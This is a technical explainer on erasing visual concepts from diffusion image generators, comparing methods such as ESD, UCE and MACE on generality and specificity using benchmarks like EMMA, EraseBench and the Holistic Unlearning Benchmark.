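# Specificity versus generality in erasing visual concepts from image generators

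## How a concept is erased from an image generator

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator, or intervening while it runs, so that it stops depicting a chosen concept. This target concept can be an object such as a horse, a particular painter's style or a celebrity's face. An erasure needs generality, meaning that the target does not appear however a user asks for it, even in prompts that never name it. It also needs specificity, meaning that the generator still depicts everything else as well as before, including things that closely resemble the target.

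### From a prompt to a picture

Most erasure methods work on diffusion models, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion and FLUX. A diffusion model is a neural network used to remove noise from images. Engineers train it by mixing random noise into images and adjusting the network until it can predict the noise they added. To make a new image, a sampling program starts from pure noise and, at each of many steps, subtracts part of the noise the network predicts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 steps per image in its comparison of erasure methods.

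Running this process on every pixel takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, therefore first compress each image into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and add and remove noise only in the latent. A decoder then turns the finished latent back into pixels. Stable Diffusion follows this design. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), its denoising network, a U-Net, has about 860 million parameters, and its text encoder has 123 million.

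The text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word. Write $c$ for these vectors, $z_t$ for the noisy latent at step $t$, $\epsilon$ for the noise that the engineers added, and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$. Training then minimizes the average squared error of the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\right\|_2^2$$

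The vectors reach the U-Net through layers called cross-attention, which sit at several depths of the network. Each layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's internal description of the half-finished image, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are matrices of trained weights. Every position in the image yields a query, and every word yields a key and a value. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each word fits each position, dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into weights that add to one. Each position then receives the weighted sum of the values. In "a horse in a field", the patch where an animal is taking shape can draw mostly on the value of "horse", and the patch below it on the value of "field".

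Since the keys and values come from the text alone, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are an obvious place to intervene, but they do not hold the whole concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of cars, one generated with the word "car" in the prompt and one without. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word. Self-attention, in which positions of the image exchange information, helped to form the car in both cases.

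Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers that process text and image together. *EraseAnything++* (2026) points out that FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so methods built around those layers cannot be applied to it directly. Some of the old structure seems to survive, however. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports that, in a test on FLUX, swapping the value vectors of two prompts turned a cat into a dog and a dog into a cat, while swapping the keys changed little. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) gets its matrix edit to work on FLUX by applying it to certain embedding layers instead. But the main results of Wang and colleagues, and those of many earlier papers, come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and how much of the detail holds for its successors is an open question.

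### Why developers do not simply retrain

The obvious way to stop a model from drawing something is to leave it out of the training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained version 2.0 on images filtered for explicit content, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues then tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 benchmark prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector counted 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Full retraining had reduced the number of such images by a little under half, and users complained that the pictures had become worse.

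Filtering the finished images takes little compute. The first Stable Diffusion release included a filter that replaced any image it detected as unsafe with a black one. But the code and weights were public, so anyone could switch the filter off. This is a large part of the case for editing the weights themselves, because the developer can then publish the model without relying on a separate component that users could remove.

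Besides blocking explicit content, erasure can stop a generator from imitating artists. Artists objected that users could type "art in the style of" followed by a name and get a passable imitation, and some of them sued. Gandikota and colleagues tested style erasure on four modern artists and the series "Ajin: Demi-Human", all of which had reportedly been imitated. Protected characters raise similar concerns about copyright, and the faces of real people raise concerns about privacy. Black Forest Labs (2026), the company behind FLUX, uses erasure in addition to data filtering. It removes known child sexual abuse material from its training data, then fine-tunes the trained model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, in order to prevent such material and nonconsensual intimate images.

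Concept erasure differs from the older problem of machine unlearning, which is to make a model behave as if it had never seen particular training examples. In erasure, the developer usually has only the model and the name of the concept, and nobody can list the images from which a model learned what a horse looks like.

### The basic objective

Those two things are enough. The simplest recipe trains the model to treat a request for the target as if it were a request for nothing in particular. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, write down this common core of several earlier methods. With the latent and the step spelled out, it is

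$$\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{c_e\in E}\left\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c_e,t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c_n,t)\right\|_2^2$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the original model, which stay frozen, and $\theta'$ for the weights of the edited model, which begin as a copy of them.
- $E$ is the set of descriptions to erase, and $c_e$ is one of them, such as "horse".
- $c_n$ is a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty string.
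- $z_t$ is again the noisy latent at step $t$, and the two $\epsilon$ terms are the noise predictions of the edited and the original model.
- The double bars measure the distance between the two predictions, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages its square over the descriptions in $E$.

The formula has the same form as the training objective above, but its target is the original model's prediction for the neutral prompt instead of the noise that was actually added. Once the edited model's prediction for "horse" is close to that target, "horse" affects the denoising the way "a photo" does, and the model draws whatever it would draw without instructions.

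Gandikota and colleagues go a step further in their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). They start from the idea that an image should become less probable the better the target describes it, and arrive at a training goal that lies beyond neutral:

$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c_e,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,c_e,t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t)\right]$$

A prediction written without $c$ uses no prompt. The bracket is therefore the change that the word "horse" makes to the predicted noise, and $\eta$ sets how far the edited model's prediction shifts in the opposite direction. When $\eta=0$, the rule reduces to the basic objective with an empty prompt. In each round of training, the model being edited partly denoises an image for the target prompt. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without. The program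 combines the two predictions by the rule above and adjusts the edited weights slightly to bring the edited model's prediction closer to the result. In the original experiments, 1,000 such updates were enough, with no photographs of the target.

Both formulas constrain the model only at the prompts in $E$. Neither has a term for a prompt about jockeys, whose images should change, or for one about donkeys, whose images should stay the same. The effect on those prompts depends on how the change spreads through weights that many concepts share. Bui and colleagues write that "no specific part of the model's weights is solely responsible for a single concept". Much of the later work adds terms and restrictions to steer this spread.

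### Three families of methods

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) sorts the methods by how they make the change.

Closed-form editing calculates new matrices by solving an equation, without training. The standard example is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023). UCE rewrites $W_K$ and $W_V$ so that the target's text vector yields the keys and values of a substitute, such as "art" for an artist's name, and takes less than a minute.

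Fine-tuning, to which ESD belongs, adjusts the weights little by little through further training.

Inference-time interventions alter the computation during image generation without changing the weights. For example, they can change the text vectors, steer each denoising step away from the target concept, or switch off internal features associated with it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the intervention, just as they could without the old safety filter.

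Of the thirteen methods that Wang and colleagues compare, two are closed-form, seven use fine-tuning and four act at inference time.

### Horse, jockey, donkey

Wang and colleagues' main example, the horse, illustrates the whole subject well. Suppose a developer has erased "horse" from Stable Diffusion. Three prompts give a first idea of the result.

After "horse" is erased, the prompt "a photo of a horse" should produce a picture with no horse. This tests efficacy, which is how reliably the target is absent when the prompt names it.

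"A jockey at the racetrack" is an indirect prompt, which tests generality by leading to the target without naming it. A successful erasure of "horse" produces a jockey without a horse, and any horse that still appears is called leakage. The risk of leakage is considerable because the model learned from captions in which jockeys, saddles and racetracks appear with horses, and because text encoders often respond more to the collection of words in a prompt than to its exact meaning. When Wang and colleagues gave the unedited model indirect prompts of this kind, an automatic classifier found a horse in 75.5% of the pictures, which is the baseline for any erasure of "horse".

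The prompt "A donkey in a field" tests specificity. A donkey is a neighbor of the target, a different concept that resembles it, and it should look the same as it did before the edit. If the donkey is mangled or missing, the edit has caused collateral loss. To distinguish this loss from a general decline, researchers also prompt the model for unrelated control concepts, such as a cactus.

Specificity and generality are each easy to achieve if one gives up the other. An eraser that checks the prompt for the word "horse" and substitutes "a photo" when it finds it has nearly perfect efficacy. Its specificity is also nearly perfect, because every prompt without the word goes to an untouched model, and only a few unrelated prompts, such as one for a horse chestnut tree, are caught by mistake. But none of the indirect prompts contains the word, so the check never triggers and horses still appear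 in 75.5% of those pictures. An eraser that returns a blank image for every prompt is fully general, since no wording can produce a horse, but it has no specificity, since it can't produce a donkey or a cactus either.

A program can also mix the two methods, returning a blank image half the time and applying the word check otherwise. Leakage then falls to about 38%, and about half of the donkeys still appear. Changing the odds trades one failing against the other along a straight line. Because this requires no understanding of how the model represents horses, a serious method has to do better than that line.

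In the horse test of Wang and colleagues, ESD preserves neighboring concepts better than a mixture of the two trivial erasers would. With ESD, 33.5% of pictures from indirect prompts still show a horse. A mixture with the same leakage would keep about 44% of the neighbors, whereas ESD keeps 81% of the original model's accuracy on them. ESD does worse than the mixture on efficacy, since it still draws a recognizable horse for 20% of the prompts that ask for one by name.

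## Generality: what an erasure must cover

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls an erasure general if it removes a concept "regardless of its expression and the context in which it appears". Wang and colleagues' theoretical definition is stricter, requiring that the probability of the picture containing the target stay below a small fixed number for every possible prompt. Nobody can test every prompt, so researchers test a sample, and how general a method looks depends heavily on which prompts they choose.

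### From the name to its associations

Indirect prompts vary in how close they are to the target's name. The further a prompt is from that name, the more of the model's knowledge an erasure has to cover.

Compound words such as "cutecat" are the closest to the name. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) uses them in a large benchmark of erasure methods. The compound still contains the name, but the text encoder may split the string differently, so the prompt tests whether the erasure depends on exact spelling. A program that looks for the separate word "cat" would already miss it.

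Synonyms and nicknames, such as "steed" for a horse, test whether the edit also covers words that mean much the same as the erased name. A developer could still handle these by blocking a longer list of words, although people disagree about which words belong on it.

No list of terms can cover every way to describe a concept. One of EMMA's prompts for a dog begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail and a playful demeanor". None of these words means "dog", and several could also describe a person. A short description therefore tests whether the erasure works when the model has to infer the concept from ordinary words. A long description also tests whether the erasure holds when many weak clues point to the same concept.

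A context prompt such as "a jockey at the racetrack" does not describe the target, a horse. The user may not be thinking of a horse, and a picture of a jockey on foot would satisfy the request. The erasure must still cover this prompt, because the model associates jockeys with horses and may add a horse anyway.

The most distant prompts ask for something else that brings the target with it. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) erased Van Gogh's style with SPM, a method that attaches small adapters to the network, but the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced a picture in his style. They also asked the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a musician in front of "a landmark of Paris" and got the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe. Context prompts rely on two things often appearing in the same picture, whereas "Starry Night" is the title of a particular painting,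 and the style is part of how that painting looks. To block such prompts, a developer has to know which works and categories lead to the target, or use a method that finds them automatically.

### Early tests

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues made one of the first attempts to measure generality. They used a version of ESD that changes only the cross-attention layers to erase five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, including "Parisian Iron Lady" and "The metallic lacework giant of Paris". When they then prompted for the tower by name, it appeared in an average of 38 of 100 images, compared with 79 from the unedited model. They concluded that ESD responds to the meaning of a phrase and not just to its words.

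That reading is fair, but about half of the towers were still there. The test also runs in the less useful direction, since a developer normally erases the name and worries about the paraphrases. Gandikota and colleagues report only "similar results" for that case, without figures. They also did not erase an unrelated phrase for comparison, which would have shown how much of the drop came from general damage to the model.

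A year later, Lu and colleagues made generality a regular part of the evaluation. They distrusted erasures that targeted only the concept's name, because the text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt, leaving traces of the target in the other words' vectors. When they replaced the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with the vector of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy.

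One test of erasure uses the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and three synonyms for each class. The synonyms for "horse" are "equine", "steed" and "mount". After each class is erased, the generator produces 200 images from its name to measure efficacy, 600 from its synonyms to measure generality and 1,800 from the other nine classes to measure specificity. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, then classifies the images.

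Lu and colleagues define generality as removal of a concept in any wording and any context, but they measure it with single words in the template "a photo of the". Their celebrity test does not measure generality, since all five of its prompt templates contain the person's name.

The synonym figures are also hard to interpret by themselves. Forget-Me-Not, an earlier fine-tuning method, barely erased horses, since CLIP still recognized one in 99.6% of the images prompted by name. Yet CLIP recognized a horse in only 46.6% of the images prompted by synonyms, presumably because a prompt like "a photo of the mount" often produces a mountain or a picture frame, even in an unedited model.

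### The EMMA benchmark

Wei and colleagues released EMMA in December 2025 and presented it in June 2026 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. EMMA covers 206 concepts in five domains: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and 7 categories of harmful or explicit content. They tested five methods: Ablating Concepts, ESD, UCE and MACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Forget-Me-Not on version 2.1.

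For each target, the prompts include the plain name and ten compound words. ChatGPT supplied ten synonyms or nicknames and five short descriptions, then expanded the short descriptions into five long ones. Celebrities and art styles have no synonym prompts because proper names rarely have synonyms. Wei and colleagues generated 30 images per prompt and ran a classifier suited to the domain, such as a face recognizer for celebrities. The erasing score is the percentage of images in which the classifier does not find the target.

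A description is a fair test only if people can tell which concept it refers to. According to the supplement to *EMMA*, four native English speakers read 94 of the descriptions and picked the matching concept from five choices, two of which resembled the right answer. They chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones. They made no mistakes on objects and logos, but were 80% correct on art styles. Choosing among five options is easier than naming the concept unaided, but the check does rule out descriptions that are too vague for people.

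The table below gives the results for objects. The last two columns are retaining scores, the percentage of images in which the classifier finds a concept that should have survived. Wei and colleagues measured these on 15 random objects and on the 5 objects that ChatGPT judged most similar to the target.

| Model | Name | Compound | Synonym | Short description | Long description | Similar objects retained | Random objects retained |
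|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 5.7 | 23.9 | 40.9 | 29.3 | 23.2 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| Ablating Concepts | 16.5 | 26.9 | 40.6 | 25.7 | 21.2 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 87.8 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 86.8 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 73.8 | 86.0 | 93.4 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 97.8 | 90.5 | 76.4 | 70.5 | 79.4 | 91.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unedited | 7.3 | 26.9 | 44.0 | 26.7 | 21.6 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
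| Forget-Me-Not | 5.8 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 25.9 | 21.2 | 80.3 | 75.0 |

MACE gets a near-perfect score of 98.6 when the prompt names the object, but only 70.5 when the prompt uses a long description instead. ESD and UCE also do worse on descriptions than on names. Compound words cause these three methods little trouble, so the methods have learned to block more than one spelling.

The same three methods damage similar objects more than random ones. With MACE, retention is 91.6 for random objects and 79.4 for similar ones. The unedited model draws both groups equally well, so the gap comes from the edit. Ablating Concepts spares the similar objects, but only because it hardly erases anything. Forget-Me-Not damages other objects without removing the target.

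Editing does more harm in the art domain. The unedited model produces a recognizable version of similar styles in 68.7% of images, compared with 20.0% after ESD, 30.2% after UCE and 58.1% after MACE. The losses are smaller for logos, partly because the unedited model gets only about 40% of them right. The celebrity results are odd because MACE retains 89.5% of similar celebrities, more than the unedited model's 82.2%. Erasing one actor should not make the others easier to recognize, so differences of a few points in these tables deserve little trust.

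Wei and colleagues also measured side effects not tied to particular concepts. Image quality mostly held up. They compared pictures from neutral prompts such as "a person" with pictures from prompts that specify a gender or an ethnicity, and found that ESD pushed the neutral pictures further toward men in every domain. They write that ESD amplifies ethnic bias too, but on their main measure its ethnicity scores never exceed those of the unedited model.

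The classifier is another source of error. For the object domain, Wei and colleagues labeled a sample of images by hand and measured the overlap between their labels and the classifier's. The overlap was 0.97 for the unedited model and averaged 0.68 for models edited with ESD, UCE and MACE. The prompts may explain some of the drop, since the edited models also received descriptions and the unedited one did not. Still, images from edited models seem to be harder to classify, and if the classifier fails to recognize a distorted dog, the evaluation will count the dog as erased.

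### Correcting for what the model could already do

The unedited model in the first row of the table earns an erasing score of 23.2 on long descriptions because it fails to draw the object in 23.2% of those images. On synonyms it earns 40.9. Every method built on this model starts with those points. Forget-Me-Not scores 41.8 on synonyms, below the 44.0 of the unedited version 2.1, so its score is not evidence of even partial success.

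Let $S_{\text{edited}}$ and $S_{\text{unedited}}$ be the erasing scores of the edited and the unedited model on the same kind of prompt. The share of the original ability that remains after the edit is then

$$\frac{100-S_{\text{edited}}}{100-S_{\text{unedited}}}$$

For MACE, this ratio is $(100-98.6)/(100-5.7)$, or about 1.5%, with object names and $(100-70.5)/(100-23.2)$, or about 38%, with long descriptions. Given long descriptions, the unedited model draws the object in roughly 77 of every 100 images, and the edited model draws it in 29 or 30. Wei and colleagues report the baselines but don't correct for them when they quote the fall from 98.6 to 70.5.

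The same calculation for the three methods that erase objects by name gives the following shares:

| Share of original ability left | Name | Compound | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11% | 12% | 30% | 46% | 50% |
| UCE | 18% | 17% | 34% | 31% | 34% |
| MACE | 1.5% | 3% | 16% | 33% | 38% |

MACE erases a concept far better than the other methods when the prompt names it, and UCE does worst. When the prompt is a long description instead, UCE does best, leaving 34% of the model's original ability to generate the concept, compared with 38% for MACE and 50% for ESD. Choosing a method by its efficacy would therefore mean choosing MACE, which is slightly worse than UCE for users who describe what they want.

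This reversal is already visible in the raw scores, because all three methods start from the same model and the correction divides each column by a single number. The correction does change comparisons between columns. The share UCE leaves behind nearly doubles from names to synonyms, from 18% to 34%, although its raw score falls only from 82.6 to 80.1. That share then stays about the same for descriptions. ESD and MACE leave more at each step from names to long descriptions.

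UCE's weakness on names may come partly from the test setup. Wei and colleagues followed each method's original settings, so UCE replaced "cat" with "animal" while MACE replaced it with "sky". A picture of an animal is much more likely to show a cat than a picture of the sky is.

Outside the object domain, the correction matters even more. Each cell below shows the share left by name, then by long description.

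| Domain | Unedited model draws the target | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 89.7%, then 7.5% | 4%, then 28% | 0.3%, then 4% | 3%, then 32% |
| Art styles | 67.8%, then 10.9% | 3%, then 41% | 7%, then 55% | 5%, then 63% |
| Logos | 42.7%, then 15.8% | 23%, then 68% | 15%, then 73% | 24%, then 66% |
| Harmful or explicit content | 52.9%, then 39.4% | 37%, then 74% | 71%, then 85% | 35%, then 88% |

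Under long descriptions, MACE erases art styles less thoroughly than objects, even though its raw score is higher for styles (93.1 against 70.5). The unedited model reproduces a style from a long description in only 10.9% of images, so the score would be high even without erasure. After MACE, the rate is 6.9%, nearly two thirds of the original, compared with 38% for objects. For harmful content, MACE removes only about an eighth of the original ability.

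The celebrity scores are the most misleading, because the unedited model already scores 96.0 under short descriptions. The four methods built on version 1.4 score between 90.7 and 99.7. The unedited model can draw a famous singer when given her name, but when the prompt lists her traits and career highlights, it usually draws somebody else. Human readers matched 93% of the celebrity descriptions to the right person. The model seems to produce these faces mainly in response to names, so an erasure that blocks the name has little else to block. Because the unedited model draws so few recognizable faces from descriptions, a handful of descriptions or some mistakes by the face recognizer could also shift the corrected shares considerably.

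The raw numbers are still useful. A singer who wants the generator to stop producing her face cares how often it appears, and after MACE the classifier finds the described person in only 2.4% of images from long descriptions. It doesn't matter to her whether the rate is low because of the edit or because the original model was already poor at drawing her from a description. The corrected share is more useful to someone who wants to know what the method does, or who plans to use it on a newer model that follows descriptions more closely.

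### Context and associated works

EMMA tests descriptions but not context prompts. The best data on context prompts come from Wang and colleagues, who averaged leakage over five targets. After STEREO, a fine-tuning method designed to resist attempts to bring the target back, 3.5% of images from indirect prompts still contained it. After SEOT, which changes the text vectors while the model runs, the figure was 24.5%. These are raw percentages, so they too need to be compared with the rate before the edit. For the horse, that rate is 75.5%, high enough for a low figure afterward to indicate that the edit had an effect.

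Fuchi and Takagi avoid the baseline problem by keeping only prompts from which the unedited model draws the target. In their evaluation, EraseEval, GPT-4o usually writes prompts that refer to the target without naming it. They compared eleven methods on 18 concepts. For each prompt, they measured how similar the edited model's picture was to the unedited model's, on a scale up to 1, and gave zero to any picture that still contained the target. A low score can therefore mean either that the target still appears or that the edit has changed everything else in the picture.

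Van Gogh's style gives the clearest result. On a comparable scale for prompts that name him, all eleven methods score between 0.94 and 0.98, so by that measure all of them have erased the style. Under indirect prompts, seven methods score exactly zero, two score below 0.02, and one reaches 0.23. The last reaches 0.58, but it also scores zero for general image quality in a separate test, so it suppresses the style by ruining its images in general.

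Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary illustrator whose name was popular in prompts, is a much easier case. The same methods score between 0.55 and 0.92 on indirect prompts for his style. Fuchi and Takagi had to write those prompts by hand, apparently because GPT-4o produced none that worked. The model has learned some of Van Gogh's paintings by title and subject, but probably few or none of Rutkowski's.

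Indirect prompts can also bring back erased faces. On indirect prompts for Donald Trump from an existing collection, ESD scores zero, two other fine-tuning methods score below 0.02, and SPM scores 0.76, although all four had successfully erased him when prompted by name. The reassuring averages for celebrities in EMMA therefore do not apply to a person who appears in the training data often enough for the model to generate them from a description.

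A developer who wants to remove both a painting and its artist's style also cannot count on erasing one to remove the other. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to erase a single painting, "Starry Night", training on the image itself. The painting disappeared, but Van Gogh's style hardly changed in their sample pictures. When Fuchi and Takagi erased the style with SPM, it returned when they used the painting's title in a prompt.

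## Specificity: what an erasure must spare

The blank-image eraser would get a perfect erasing score in EMMA, so generality scores mean little without a measure of specificity, which is how well an edit preserves everything other than the target. That includes at least five different things, and an edit can preserve some while ruining others.

| What should survive | Example after erasing "horse" | Usual measure |
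|---|---|---|
| Unrelated concepts | A cactus | Classifier accuracy, or CLIP score and FID on everyday captions |
| Neighbors by meaning | A cow, another farm animal | Classifier accuracy |
| Neighbors by appearance | A deer, which has a similar build | Classifier accuracy |
| The parent class | Animals in general | Classifier accuracy or FID, if anyone tests it |
| Overall image quality | Sharp, undistorted pictures of anything | FID |

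A donkey belongs in both the second and the third row, but a concept can be one kind of neighbor without being the other. A key and a lock are used together but have little else in common, and a banana resembles the cartoon character Pikachu only in being yellow.

### What the usual measures miss

Classifier accuracy is the share of images in which a classifier finds what the prompt asked for. An image counts as correct if its subject is recognizable, so the measure misses blurred faces and extra legs. It also misses lost variety, which matters most for a parent class. If an edited model drew every animal as a dog, a classifier checking for animals would still mark every image correct.

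CLIP score measures how closely a picture matches its prompt. It is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that CLIP computes for the two, usually multiplied by 100. It rates the whole prompt at once, so a picture with one thing missing can still score fairly well. In *Erasing More Than Intended*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased "cat" with MACE, then asked the model for a tiger on a rocky outcrop, surrounded by mountains and a blue sky. Parts of the scene were right, but the tiger was missing.

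Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images, such as the edited model's pictures and real photographs. A neural network trained to classify photographs turns each image into a list of numbers, and FID measures how far apart the two sets are in their averages and spreads:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\left\|\mu_A-\mu_B\right\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_A+\Sigma_B-2\left(\Sigma_A\Sigma_B\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

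Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average vectors of the two sets, and $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are their covariance matrices. A lower FID is better. Because the formula pools all the images, it cannot show which concept has degraded. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee et al., 2024) computes FID with 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. Few of those captions are likely to mention a particular painter or dog breed, so a model could lose the ability to depict one with hardly any effect on its FID.

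Erasure can also damage unrelated concepts while barely changing general quality scores. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) used several methods to erase five of ten easily recognized object classes, such as churches and parachutes, while trying to keep the other five. With Ablating Concepts, FID on COCO captions rose only from 16.1 to 16.6, and the CLIP score fell from 26.4 to 25.8. Yet a classifier's first guess was right for only 44.2% of the pictures of the five classes to be kept, down from 78.0%.

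Averaging classifier accuracies over many concepts can hide just as much. Amara and colleagues also erased "cat" with Receler, a fine-tuning method that trains small added layers against prompts searched for because they bring the target back. Accuracy fell from 94% to 12% for lynxes, from 100% to 27% for tigers and from 84% to 15% for panthers, but stayed at 100% for hot air balloons and houses. Suppose that a larger test combined those three wild cats with 97 controls as robust as the balloons and houses:

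| Accuracy on | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 neighbors | 92.7% | 18.0% | 74.7 points |
| 97 controls | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All 100 concepts | 99.78% | 97.54% | 2.24 points |

Someone who saw only the last row could just as well conclude that every concept had become about two points worse. Adding more controls would shrink the drop further without making the model any better at generating tigers.

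### EraseBench: similar, related and paired concepts

EraseBench, the benchmark that Amara and colleagues built, tests neighbors separately. They asked language models for concepts entangled with each target, drew on the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and took artists from the online collection WikiArt. People then checked the candidates and removed those that existing generators consistently failed to draw. The more than 100 remaining concepts fall into four groups:

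- Visually similar objects, such as a horse with a mule, donkey, llama and tapir.
- Artists with similar styles, such as Monet with Pissarro and Sisley.
- Semantically related concepts, such as a latte with an espresso and a cappuccino, or a goldfish with a guppy and a clownfish. Amara and colleagues call this group "subset-superset", but most of its members are siblings, so it says little about parent classes.
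- Pairs, such as sun and moon, lock and key, or cup and saucer.

Some of the choices are debatable. Pandas appear as neighbors of "bear", although a panda is a bear, and the neighbors of "emerald" include the violin, apparently by mistake.

Amara and colleagues tested five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them, AdvUnlearn, trains against prompts that bring the target back, as Receler does. The researchers had Gemini Flash, a Google language model, write more than ten prompts for each concept, then generated ten images per prompt and classified them with CLIP. The first three columns below show accuracy on neighbors, which should stay high. The last shows how often CLIP still recognizes the erased object when the prompt names it, which should be low.

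| Method | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts | Erased objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% | 24.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% | 8.1% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% | 15.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% | 8.7% |

Every method except UCE lowers accuracy on similar objects by about 20 points. Accuracy on artists drops further, to a third of its original level after Receler. On the semantically related group, accuracy falls from 92.1% to 66.9% with MACE, 60.1% with AdvUnlearn and 36.7% with Receler. UCE does far less harm to related concepts, but the erased object remains recognizable in 41.8% of the images that should no longer contain it.

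The pairs show that erasing a concept can damage others that look nothing like it. When Amara and colleagues erased "lock", accuracy on keys fell from 98% to 59% with ESD and to 30% with Receler. Erasing "cup" with Receler did much less damage to saucers, where accuracy fell from 87% to 80%. The damage can also vary widely among neighbors of the same target. When "goat" was erased with AdvUnlearn, accuracy on sheep fell only from 99% to 95%, while accuracy on the ibex, a wild goat, fell from 46% to 14%.

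Some of the damage did not show up in the classifier's accuracy, because the animals were often still there but looked worse. UCE's average accuracy on similar objects and pairs fell by only two or three points, but scores from a second model, trained on human ratings to detect visual artifacts, fell by 6 to 15 points for each of the four targets reported. Eleven people from the researchers' own institution also compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that should have survived. They tended to prefer the unedited model's pictures to UCE's for quality and lack of distortion, but were closer to neutral on how well the pictures matched their labels. The panel was small, but its preferences agree with the artifact scores.

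### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark: neighbors chosen by CLIP

Language models suggested many of EraseBench's neighbors. Moon and colleagues instead select them with CLIP, reasoning that concepts with similar CLIP representations share features. Their benchmark has 33 targets: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten fictional characters and three kinds of harmful content. For each target, they pick the 100 entries in WordNet, a database of English words, with the highest CLIP scores. They generate ten images of each entry with the prompt "a photo of" and count how many show that entry. They call the result "pinpoint-ness".

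The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets only 59.2% of these pictures right, so the table also gives each method's result as a share of that baseline. All figures are averages across the four categories, weighted equally.

| Method | Nearby words drawn correctly | Share of baseline | FID on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 59.2% | 100% | 13.2 |
| UCE | 53.5% | 90% | 13.8 |
| Ablating Concepts | 52.8% | 89% | 14.2 |
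| Safe Latent Diffusion | 50.2% | 85% | 16.6 |
| Receler | 31.6% | 53% | 15.2 |
| MACE | 30.6% | 52% | 15.3 |
| ESD | 26.0% | 44% | 14.5 |
| Selective Amnesia | 13.1% | 22% | 32.6 |

FID reflects the general damage from Selective Amnesia, a fine-tuning method, but is a poor guide to how well other methods preserve nearby words. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each denoising step away from the target, has a worse FID than ESD but preserves nearly twice as many nearby words. In the celebrity category, MACE has a slightly better FID than the unedited model (13.0 against 13.2) but half the accuracy on nearby words (24.1% against 48.2%).

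This selection finds neighbors that few people would list by hand, such as "banana" for Pikachu. Before Pikachu was erased, eight of ten pictures for "banana" showed a banana. Afterward, six did with UCE, four with MACE, two with ESD and one with Receler. MACE's example picture has the wrong color, which suggests that erasing Pikachu also removed some of the yellow.

With ten images per word, a change of one or two images means little for any one word, but the averages over 100 words are more stable. Moon and colleagues conclude that erasure affects any concept close to the target in CLIP's representation. Their test cannot fully support this because they did not also run it on distant words, which would show how much of the loss depends on closeness.

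### A map of which concepts suffer

Bui and colleagues tested both near and distant concepts. Their NetFive dataset contains 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group starts from one anchor, such as the English springer, a breed of spaniel. To find related classes, they generated 500 pictures of the anchor, ran an image classifier on them and noted which other classes often appeared among its ten most likely labels. The Clumber spaniel appeared there for 315 of the 500 springer pictures and the Border collie for 39.

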